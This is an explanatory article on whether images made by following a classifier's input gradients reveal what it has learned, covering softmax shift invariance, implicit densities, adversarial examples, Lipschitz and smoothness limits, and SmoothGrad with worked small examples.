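# Interpretability from smooth input gradients: does gradient-following sampling show what a classifier has learned?

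## Input gradients and how following them makes an image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number for each class. In a neural network this function is differentiable, so we can calculate how each output would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change for one output form its input gradient. Repeatedly adjusting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output turns a photograph or random noise into an image that the classifier scores highly for the chosen class. Researchers have made such images since 2009 in the hope of seeing what a network has learned. The images often look like static when made with ordinary networks, but often look like the chosen class when the network's gradients stay small and change slowly. It is unclear whether that likeness comes from what the network uses, from its training data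 or from the method used to make the image.

The raw number for a class is its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The input gradient of an output is the list of that output's derivatives with respect to each input value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, which computes the derivatives used to train a network's weights, also computes this list in a single pass.

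### Climbing, with and without noise

Gradient ascent repeats one update, where x is the current image, z the chosen logit and η the step size:

x ← x + η ∇z(x)

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values a and b measured from a mid-grey of zero. The classifier has two classes, one with the logit 2a − b and the other with a logit of 0 everywhere. The input gradient of the first logit is (2, −1) at every point. The image starts at (0, 0), where the probability of the first class is 0.5. Adding 0.1 times the gradient moves the image to (0.2, −0.1) and raises the logit to 0.5. After ten such steps the image is (2, −1), the logit is 5, and the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), about 0.993. Further steps would each add another 0.5 to the logit without limit, which is why practical versions clip the pixels to a legal range or penalise large values.

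Langevin sampling adds noise to the climb. It needs a probability density p over images, and the update, as *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* gives it in 2019, is

x ← x + (η/2) ∇log p(x) + √η n

where n is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The gradient of log p is known as the score. As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the images become true random draws from p, under some regularity conditions. A classifier comes with no such density, but Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that one can read its logits as log-densities that lack only a normalising constant. The result is the classifier's implicit density.

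In the two-pixel case, the bare logit has no peak. Subtracting (a² + b²)/2 from it keeps the pixel values from growing without limit and creates a peak at (2, −1). Plain gradient ascent ends there from every starting point. In Langevin sampling with small steps, the noise keeps the pixels moving around the peak, and the samples form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel. The difference between the two methods is modest with two pixels, but with 150,528, a typical sample from the same kind of cloud lies about 388 units from the peak (the square root of the number of inputs), so the peak is very unlike a typical sample.

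In practice the noise is usually far too weak for this to apply. With a step size of 2, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, because at the proper ratio the noise overwhelms the gradient. In the two-pixel example, noise at a hundredth of its proper strength shrinks the cloud to a hundredth of its width. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, rebuilt the same model and tried a sampler that alternates noisy steps with noise-free ones. It did no better overall, and the theoretical guarantees for such samplers require noise that shrinks on a schedule, so they do not cover a constant 0.01 either. Many images called Langevin samples from a classifier are therefore closer to the results of gradient ascent than to random draws.

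### From hidden units to classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique as activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They applied it to hidden units in small networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits or from 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset. They tried nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because the response of a third-layer unit could in principle have had many separate peaks.

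Four years later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to the classes of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from a blank image and maximised a class's logit minus a penalty on the image's squared length. They chose the logit over the softmax probability because a class's probability can rise when the other classes' logits fall, and the images were less distinct when they tried probabilities. By 2017 the practice was called feature visualisation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less sure why, since the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

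All of these teams constrained the image in some way. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) wrote the whole family of methods as one update with three adjustable terms. One pulls towards images in general, one pulls towards the chosen class, and one adds noise. Plain ascent keeps only the class term, which they linked to unrecognisable images. They also said that leaving out the noise reduces variety.

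### Why the climb usually ends in static

A standard classifier is trained for accuracy, with nothing to control its gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability in AlexNet, a leading network of the time, until that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that training images occupy, and training for accuracy doesn't penalise high scores in the rest of it.

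Measurements on more recent networks fit this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, followed the gradient from random noise until a network gave the target class a probability above 0.9, then counted the directions in which the finished images varied. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs, the count was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, gave equally high counts for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish. Some of this variation must come from the starting points, since random noise already varies in every direction and the process stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. But the count would be far lower if the process had to make every image cat-like, because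 the finished images would then resemble one another. The high count therefore suggests that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat".

The architecture also contributes to the high-frequency pattern. Layers that skip or merge neighbouring pixels leave a checkerboard in the gradient. Olah and colleagues traced part of the pattern to these layers but did not claim to understand the rest.

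The same climb, started from a photograph and stopped early, produces an adversarial example, an input that looks unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the discovery of these examples and showed that a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the arithmetic for a linear score. If each of n inputs is shifted by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. In the two-pixel classifier, m is 1.5, so a shift of 0.001 per pixel adds 0.003 to the logit. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same sizes, the same shift adds about 226. Random shifts of that size mostly cancel out and move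 the logit by about 0.6.

An image that looks like static can still accurately show what raises a classifier's score. In one experiment, they fitted a logistic regression, which is a single layer of weights, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst-case perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That perturbation follows exactly from the weights, which are the whole model, yet a person looking at it would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

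It is less clear how far the linear arithmetic applies to deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the path connecting them than along a random direction. That rules out the strict version of the explanation. The dependence on dimension has held up better. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change needed to fool a classifier on one image set fell about fifteenfold as the resolution setting rose from 64 to 400, though the experiment could not separate the effects of geometry, the data and the networks.

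Static may also contain real information about the classes. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on adversarial examples, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and vice versa. The model did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help predict the class. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks reveals recognisable shapes, such as a frog. A single network's static seems to mix class information with quirks of that network.

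### Steepness and smoothness

Two different limits on a classifier have similar names. The Lipschitz constant of an output is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and it caps the length of the gradient. Gradient smoothness limits how fast the gradient itself changes from point to point. If the output is the height of a hill, the first limits how steep the hill can be, and the second limits how suddenly its slope can change.

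Either limit can hold without the other. The two-pixel logit's gradient has length √5, about 2.24, and is the same at every input, so it is perfectly smooth however large the weights are. The function 0.001 × sin(1000x) is never steeper than 1, but its slope changes sign about every 0.003 units. Multiplying a logit by 10 multiplies both limits by 10 without changing the gradient's direction. For that reason, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the curvature at a point by the length of the gradient there. By this measure, a model can be steep and still nearly linear, and they expect such a model to be easy to fool.

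Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something close to this for convolutional networks with random weights, smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. With probability at least 0.95, one small gradient step flips the network's decision. The core of the proof is short:

- The output at the starting image is at most some constant a in size.
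- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, enough to move it past zero. The attack works because the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Smoothness alone does not protect a network whose gradient is large compared with its output. These networks are untrained, so the weakness does not depend on anything they learned.

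### Three questions for one image

An image made by following an output's gradient could show what raises that output anywhere in input space, what the model relies on when it classifies natural inputs, or what the training data look like.

The answers can differ even with two pixels. Suppose the two pixels are equally bright in every natural image, so a = b. On those images the logit 2a − b equals a, and the classifier responds to overall brightness. But the climb ends at (2, −1), with one bright pixel beside one dark one. This correctly answers the question about input space as a whole, but it is misleading about what drives decisions on natural images, where the two pixels never differ. It also doesn't show how often the training images were bright or dark.

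The line a = b represents the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs lie. The gradient (2, −1) splits into (0.5, 0.5), which runs along the line, and (1.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular, off-manifold part accounts for nine tenths of the gradient's squared length.

Here, an image is faithful if it correctly shows what the model relies on for natural inputs. Looking at the image cannot settle whether it is faithful. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one hidden unit, and it suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, which made fur texture the better guess. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this guess, and one of them showed a spoon with fur-like colour and texture.

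Changing the network can also produce a readable image. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) notes that visualisations of standard vision models are often hard to interpret and puts them in an appendix. Its main text shows images from robust classifiers, which are trained so that small input changes barely alter the output. These images are evidence about the robust classifiers. Whether they also describe a standard classifier depends on how much robust training changed what the network uses.

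## Theory: what a classifier's gradient depends on

Two classifiers can give every image the same class probabilities and still have different input gradients. Training for accuracy therefore does not determine what an image made by gradient ascent will look like. The problem is worst for the logit, the output researchers have usually preferred to maximize.

### Adding the same function to every logit

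The softmax ignores any number added to all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can vary from image to image. Let g be any differentiable function of the image x, and add g(x) to every logit. The probability of class k becomes

exp(zₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = eᵍ exp(zₖ) / (eᵍ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

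Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged on every input, but it changes the gradient of logit k from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g.

Suppose a classifier has a single input x and two logits, x and −x. Ten steps of gradient ascent on the first logit, starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1, lead to x = 1, where the first class has a probability of 0.88. Adding −3x to both logits makes them −2x and −4x. Their difference is still 2x, so the class probabilities at every x stay the same. But the gradient of the first logit is now −2, and the same procedure leads to x = −2. There the first logit has risen from 0 to 4, but the second has risen to 8, so the probability of the first class has dropped to 0.018.

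Because g can be any function, gradient ascent on a logit can be made to end at any image. If g(x) = −‖x − t‖² − z₁(x) for a target image t, the first logit becomes −‖x − t‖², and ascent on it ends at t. The classifier still labels every image as it did before, but if the first class is "cat" and t is a photograph of a teapot, its visualisation of "cat" is a teapot.

Log-probabilities escape this problem. The log-probability of class k is zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and adding g to every logit raises both terms by g, which cancels. Its gradient is

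∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

The gradient of log pₖ is the logit gradient of class k minus the average logit gradient over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. For this reason, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes backpropagation from the softmax output, unlike backpropagation from a logit, as a weighted contrast between classes. In the example, the gradient of log p₁ is 2(1 − p₁) both before and after the shift. The shift also leaves the difference between two logits unchanged, because g cancels.

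Maximising probabilities produces worse pictures than maximising logits, which counts against the obvious fix of maximising a log-probability. Difficulty in optimising through the softmax may not be the reason, because *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent objective, generally easier to optimise, gave no better results than raw probabilities.

### How large the shift is in trained networks

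No ordinary training run would produce the teapot. The practical question is how much of a shared function the logits of a normally trained network contain. Examining the final layer partly answers this.

That layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of hidden-unit activations plus a constant, so each hidden unit has one weight per class. Raising all of a unit's weights by the same amount shifts every logit equally and leaves the loss unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives from this symmetry that the loss gradient never changes the sum of those weights. The sum keeps its random starting value unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and makes the sum decay exponentially to zero. In a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, the sums measured during training matched the predicted curves almost perfectly.

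Once the sums reach zero, the logits add up to the same constant for every image. Each logit then equals its gap from the average logit plus a constant, and no shift can alter that gap. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the sums halve about every 69,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.0001 and about every 1,400 steps with 0.005. Even without weight decay, the shared part is small initially. If a layer for 1,000 classes starts with independent random weights centred on zero, the average of a unit's weights is typically about 1/32 the size of a single weight.

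Experiments on heat maps fit this. GradCAM uses the gradient of a logit to mark the regions of an image that support a class. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) replaced the logit with its difference from the mean of the other classes' logits and compared the maps on 5,000 images, using four networks with standard ImageNet training. The two kinds of map matched, as they should if the logits add up to a constant. In that case, subtracting the mean of the other 999 logits only multiplies the gradient by 1.001, and rescaling the maps for the comparison removes that factor.

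Some shared part does seem to survive training. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a generator that reconstructs images from a network's logits alone. Adding a constant to all the logits of a robust ResNet-152 mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. The effect was weaker in a standard network. Brightening the input image also shifted the robust network's logits. The loss doesn't reward such a link, so the paper attributes it to a bias of the training procedure. The constants were small, at most 0.3 for the robust network and 0.1 for the standard one, and with larger shifts the standard network's reconstructions lost meaningful content. Real images probably don't shift the logits by much more than these constants.

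The shift argument proves that a logit's gradient can be unrelated to the classifier's decisions, but in ordinary networks the effect is probably minor. Subtracting the average logit before gradient ascent removes it with little extra computation, though the resulting gradient is still not that of a log-probability. If a network splits its probability equally between "husky" and "wolf" for a photograph, the gradient of the log-probability of "husky" depends on the difference between the husky and wolf logits. The gradient of the adjusted logit depends instead on the difference between the husky logit and the average over all classes, most of which are irrelevant to that photograph.

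### A ripple in the loss

Srinivas and Fleuret gave another argument, which also applies to log-probabilities. For a single image, the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.01 but changes the gradient by up to 10, because the derivative of the added term is 10 cos(1000x).

In the one-input classifier, the ripple changes the probability of the first class by at most about 1%, but it changes the gradient of log p₁ at x = 0 from 1 to −9. At a point 0.003 further along, the gradient with the ripple is about 11. Gradient ascent from x = 0 with very small steps would move in the wrong direction and stop at the nearest crest, about 0.0015 away. Following the gradient of a different output doesn't help, because the ripple is in the probabilities themselves.

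Much weaker ripples can reverse the gradient where the classifier is confident. At x = 3, the first class has a probability of 0.9975, and the gradient of its log-probability is only about 0.005, so a disturbance that changes the slope by 0.01 could reverse it. They note that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero for highly confident inputs, so a little noise from training can dominate the gradient there. Gradient ascent on a class probability ends in such a region.

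A ripple added directly to the loss can push a probability slightly above one. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, built a version that always gives valid probabilities, and proved that it exists for almost any problem in which the input leaves some doubt about the label. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for a class at each step can steer the image towards that class, so a wrong gradient steers it wrongly.

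They also simulated a problem with 50 inputs, in which the true probability of the target class depends only on the first input and varies between 0.2 and 0.8. They introduced an error by multiplying this probability by 1 + sin(nx₁)/n over part of the input space, so a larger n gives a finer and shallower ripple. As n went from 10 to 1,000, the excess loss (the increase in average loss due to the error) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. With ripples of height 1/√n, the excess loss fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error grew from about 4 to 300. The loss used to train a classifier can therefore approach its minimum while the classifier's gradient becomes less accurate.

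These ripples are constructed by hand, so they show what a low loss permits but not how often training produces anything similar. Sahu and colleagues also proved that the problem goes away if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities.

### Logits as log-densities

If accuracy leaves the gradient so free, it is puzzling that following it ever produces a recognisable object. One possible explanation starts from the implicit density that Grathwohl and colleagues found in the logits. They defined a joint density over images and classes:

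p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Adding up the classes gives a density over images alone:

p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)) / Z

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and leaves exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax, so the joint density reproduces the classifier's probabilities exactly. This only requires Z to be finite, which it is when the logits are continuous and the pixel values are bounded. The one-input example also needs bounds on x, such as −3 and 3.

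Z is usually impossible to compute, but it doesn't depend on x and so disappears from the gradient. The same goes for the overall probability of each class. Hence

∇log p(x | y) = ∇z_y(x)

and the logit gradient is the score of the implicit density for class y. Taking logarithms of the joint density also shows what a logit consists of:

z_y(x) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + log Z

The classification loss constrains only the first term, because the second does not affect the softmax output. Adding g to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but multiplies p(x) by eᵍ, apart from a new normalising constant. For example, with the logits x and −x, p(x) is highest at both ends of the range from −3 to 3. Adding −3x to both logits makes p(x) highest at −3, where it is about 80,000 times as high as at 0. Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to train p(x) to match real images, which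 ordinary training does not do.

On this reading, gradient ascent on a logit climbs to a peak of the class's implicit density. The L2 penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used in effect multiplies that density by a Gaussian centred on a blank image. Later methods added other assumptions about natural images, and many also moved the image randomly between steps, which resembles the noise in Langevin sampling. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore described feature visualisation as biased sampling from the implicit density.

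### Density or decision

Someone who visualises a class usually wants to know why the network assigns that class to an image, which is a question about p(y | x). A sample from p(x | y) instead shows what images of the class are like according to the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that such samples may be of limited use for interpreting a classifier and advised practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients.

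The two can differ even when the density is perfectly accurate. Suppose an image has two inputs, a and b, where b is the brightness of the background. Images of the first class scatter around (1, 3) and those of the second around (−1, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in each input. Let the logits equal the true log-densities, apart from a shared constant:

z₁ = −((a − 1)² + (b − 3)²)/2

z₂ = −((a + 1)² + (b − 3)²)/2

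Ascent on the first logit ends at (1, 3), which is an accurate picture of a typical member of the class. But z₁ − z₂ = 2a, so the bright background does not affect the decision, though a person looking at the picture could easily think it does.

The gradient of log p₁ is (2(1 − p₁), 0), which correctly ignores the background. But following it leaves b where it started and raises a without limit, even to values like 10 that practically never occur in images of the first class. Following the logit's gradient instead gives a realistic image, though with an irrelevant background. This realism may partly explain why logits make better-looking pictures.

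Still, density and decision are not independent. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, wrote Bayes' rule for the best possible classifier in terms of gradients:

∇log p(y = i | x) = ∇log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) ∇log p(x | y = j)

The decision gradient is the score of one class minus the weighted average of all the scores, so anything that every class shares, such as the background in the example, cancels. This is the earlier formula for the gradient of a log-probability, with scores in place of logit gradients. Every decision therefore depends on the densities of all the classes and how common each class is, not just on the density of one class.

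The objection is therefore strong against a single image presented as the explanation of a decision, but weaker against a comparison between classes. At any given image, the p(x) term is the same in the logit gradients for "dog" and "cat", so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If two climbs start from the same noise and use the same settings, only the classification part can make them start to diverge. In the example, subtracting the finished images gives (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0), which removes the background completely because the two classes have the same shape. In general, once the climbs have separated, they pass through different images, where the gradient of p(x) also differs. The p(x) term can then add details that suit a dog, such as a shadow on the ground, whether or not they affect the decision.

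The images need not describe the training data either, because the implicit density belongs to the network and may be nothing like the true one. Srinivas and Fleuret checked this in a ResNet-18 with 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They couldn't compute densities, because Z is unknown, but Z cancels from the ratio of a noisy image's density to the original's, which is exp(z(x + noise) − z(x)). On average, the network gave photographs with added noise a higher density than the originals. They hypothesized that gradients look structured when the implicit density is close to the true one, and tested this by training networks to bring the two densities closer together or move them further apart.

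Another option is to replace the unwanted term. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimising a class probability together with a learned model of natural images recovers a generative model of that class. In the notation above, this means adding a chosen log p(x) to the classifier's log p(y | x). The result has the same form as a logit, but the researcher knows the source of the second term. The article warns that it may be unclear which parts of the finished picture came from the classifier and which from the added model. The same problem arises with a plain logit, whose second term is an accident of training.

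### Many gradients for one behaviour

In a later blog post, *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas presents the trouble with gradients as one case of a general problem. Training minimises a loss on outputs, while interpretability studies internals, such as gradients and hidden features. Many different internals produce the same behaviour, and they can lead to different interpretations. For example, one can apply an invertible transformation to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer, which may make the features unintelligible without changing the network's outputs. Two models can also agree at infinitely many points and still have very different gradients. Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth, so that their internals are less arbitrary.

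A reader replied under the post that agreement at infinitely many points is the wrong framing. The reader argued that the models in question "agree nearly everywhere of interest" and disagree in regions people don't care about, such as arbitrary directions off the data manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) supports this view by proving that agreement on the data manifold does not constrain the gradient perpendicular to it at all.

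The two-pixel classifier's logit, 2a − b, is the c = 1 case of the family a + c(a − b). Every member of this family equals a on natural images, where a = b, but the gradient, (1 + c, −c), depends on c. It is (2, −1) when c = 1 and (11, −10) when c = 10. The gradient's component along the line a = b is always (0.5, 0.5), so the gradients differ only in the component perpendicular to that line.

But the reply works only when two models agree exactly along the whole manifold, since their slopes along it must then agree too. Training provides only a finite number of images and never fits them perfectly. The ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) is zero at evenly spaced points about 0.003 apart, and its slope at each of them is 10 or −10. Two models could therefore agree exactly on every training image that falls on such a point and still have opposite gradients there, in a direction that stays on the manifold.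 The shift g can change a logit's gradient in any direction, on or off the manifold, without changing any probability.

The regions off the data matter little to someone who only wants to know how a classifier treats ordinary photographs. They matter more for gradient ascent, which starts from noise or soon leaves the photographs behind, so its images come from regions where the data give the least information about how the classifier should behave. There may be no correct gradient there. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, because the density of every class is zero and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A trained network's gradient in directions off the manifold must therefore come from its architecture, its initial weights and the way it was trained, including any limit that the training places on the gradient.

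## Theory: what a limit on the gradient adds

Limiting the gradient's length and limiting how fast it changes solve different problems. If two classifiers have slowly changing gradients and nearly the same outputs throughout a region, their gradients there are also nearly the same. A limit on length mainly affects the gradient in directions where the training images don't vary, and only if it is strict enough to conflict with accuracy. Neither limit guarantees that an image made by gradient ascent faithfully shows what the classifier has learned.

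### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing all of a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same, and every logit gradient keeps its direction but has its length divided by L. Gradient ascent with a step size L times larger then passes through the same images as before, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself constrain what the images will look like.

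Dividing the logits by a constant does change the probabilities. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LiST* that temperature scaling uses the same operation to make a network's confidence match its accuracy, and showed that it cannot make a classifier more robust. Let the margin M be the gap between the correct logit and the highest of the others, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits. Changing the image by a distance r changes the gap between two logits by at most √2 L r, where the √2 allows for the two logits moving in opposite directions. So no change shorter than M/(√2 L) can alter the decision. This division scales M and L by the same factor, so that distance stays the same.

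The two-pixel classifier with the logits 2a − b and 0 has a Lipschitz constant of √5, about 2.24. At the image (1, 1) its margin is 1, which guarantees that the decision stays the same within a distance of 0.32. Dividing the logits by 2.24 reduces the constant to 1 and the margin to 0.45, but the guaranteed distance is still 0.32 and gradient ascent still makes one pixel brighter and the other darker.

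The limit doesn't restrict the decision boundary either. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for two separate classes of any shape, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 classifies every input correctly and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the distance to the nearest boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. In one demonstration, a 1-Lipschitz network learned such a function for an almost fractal boundary.

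A limit on the gradient's length tightly restricts its direction only when the classifier's output must rise almost as steeply as the limit allows. Suppose an output must rise by M along a straight line of length d between two images. Its average slope along the line is M/d, and the limit allows at most L. If the ratio M/(Ld) is 1, the gradient must point exactly along the line the whole way. If the ratio is 0.5, the gradient can be 60 degrees off throughout, and if it is 0.01, almost any direction is possible. Some 1-Lipschitz networks are trained with a loss from optimal transport to push this ratio towards 1.

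A strict limit on the Lipschitz constant can also rule out adding an arbitrary function to all the logits, which would change their gradients but not the probabilities. For example, the one-input classifier with logits x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of √2, about 1.4. Adding −3x to both logits reverses the first one's gradient and raises the constant to about 4.5. To keep the same probabilities, the two slopes must differ by 2. A limit of √2 also requires their squares to sum to at most 2, and only the slopes 1 and −1 meet both conditions. A limit of 4.5 would still allow the misleading version with −3x added.

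Limiting the gradient during training can therefore do more than dividing the logits afterwards. Chiron and colleagues trained networks under a range of limits and found that confidence best matched accuracy at a Lipschitz constant of about 32. If the limit only rescaled the logits, a network trained with a constant of 1 would have needed its logits multiplied by about 32 to get the best match, but the best factor was about 1.85. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy of the more tightly limited network.

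### When similar outputs mean similar gradients

Limiting how fast the gradient can change rules out ripples such as 0.01 sin(1000x), which changes an output by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. Suppose two functions differ by at most e everywhere, and the gradient of each changes by at most b per unit of distance. At any point x, let s be the difference between their slopes in the direction where the slopes differ most.

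- Moving a distance t from x reduces the difference in slope by at most 2bt. Over that distance, the gap between the functions therefore changes by at least st − bt².
- The same holds in the opposite direction, so between x − t and x + t the gap changes by at least 2st − 2bt².
- The gap always lies between −e and e, so it can't change by more than 2e.

It follows that s ≤ e/t + bt for every distance t. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(e/b), which gives

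s ≤ 2√(eb)

This is a form of an inequality that Edmund Landau first proved. With e = 0.01 and b = 1, the gradients differ by at most 0.2. The bound doesn't apply to the ripple because the ripple's slope changes at a rate of up to 10,000. A ripple of the same height that stays within b = 1, such as 0.01 sin(10x), has a slope of at most 0.1.

In this example the best t is 0.1, so the two functions only have to agree within 0.1 of x, but they have to agree there in every direction. Training data don't ensure this, because the loss compares outputs with labels only at the training images, which lie on or near the data manifold. The functions a + c(a − b) all agree on natural images, but their gradients, (1 + c, −c), can differ by any amount. These functions have no curvature, so no limit on curvature excludes any of them.

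Sahu and colleagues proved a version in which the outputs only have to agree on average. If the excess loss is ε² and the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, the mean squared error of the log-probability's gradient is at most proportional to dε, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. They also constructed a case that reaches this rate, so no general proof can improve on it. Landau's inequality has the same form, since its limit on the gradient's squared error, 4eb, is proportional to the error in the output. To halve the typical gradient error that the bound allows, the excess loss has to fall to a sixteenth of its value.

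Their average is taken over the images a diffusion model encounters, which are photographs with Gaussian noise added. The noise spreads these images across the whole input space, so a classifier trained on them gets information about directions off the manifold. A classifier trained only on clean photographs gets no such information, and the theorem does not cover its gradients at images that look like static.

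Smoothness also does not remove the arbitrary part of the logit, since a function added to every logit can itself be smooth, as −3x is. Landau's inequality applies to two outputs that are close, but two logits can be far apart even when they produce identical probabilities.

### Averaging the gradient over noise

One can also smooth an existing network instead of training a smoother one. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a method of the same name for heat maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a class's output. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results. The paper conjectured that maps made from a single gradient look noisy because the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. As evidence, it followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line between two images that looked the same to a person. The derivatives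 changed considerably, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. The paper also acknowledged that the noisy map may be accurate and the network may rely on scattered pixels.

The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a different function. Let f be the classifier's output and n standard Gaussian noise, and let E stand for the average over that noise. The smoothed function is

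f_σ(x) = E f(x + σn)

and its gradient is

∇f_σ(x) = E ∇f(x + σn) = E[n f(x + σn)] / σ

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) proved the first equality for networks in general. The second follows from integration by parts, and it limits the gradient's length when f is a probability. The component of n in any one direction is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average of this component times f is largest when f is 1 wherever the component is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. That largest average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the smoothed gradient has a length of at most 0.4/σ, even if f jumps from 0 to 1.

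Smoothing also limits how fast the gradient changes. Wang and colleagues proved that the rate is at most 2F/σ², where F is the largest absolute value of f. Subtracting ½ from a probability leaves its gradient unchanged and reduces F to ½, so the limit for probabilities is 1/σ². Smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.01 shrinks the ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) by a factor of e⁵⁰, effectively removing it, but leaves a straight slope unchanged.

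These guarantees apply to f_σ, not to f. Suppose a function has a slope of −1 within 0.01 of zero and a slope of 1 everywhere else. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its averaged slope at zero is about 0.84, even though a small increase in x lowers the function's output. Which slope is more useful depends on how large a change in x one wants to understand.

For images, the change is large. *SmoothGrad* found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps. At 15%, a noisy copy of a 224-by-224 colour photograph lies about 58 units from the original, compared with 388 units between an all-black image and an all-white one. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients at visibly grainy images, which the network may process differently from the clean photograph. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*,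 describe SmoothGrad as more faithful to the smoothed classifier than to the original. Using f_σ to classify images as well removes the problem, because the map then describes the classifier in use.

### Gradients that lie along the manifold

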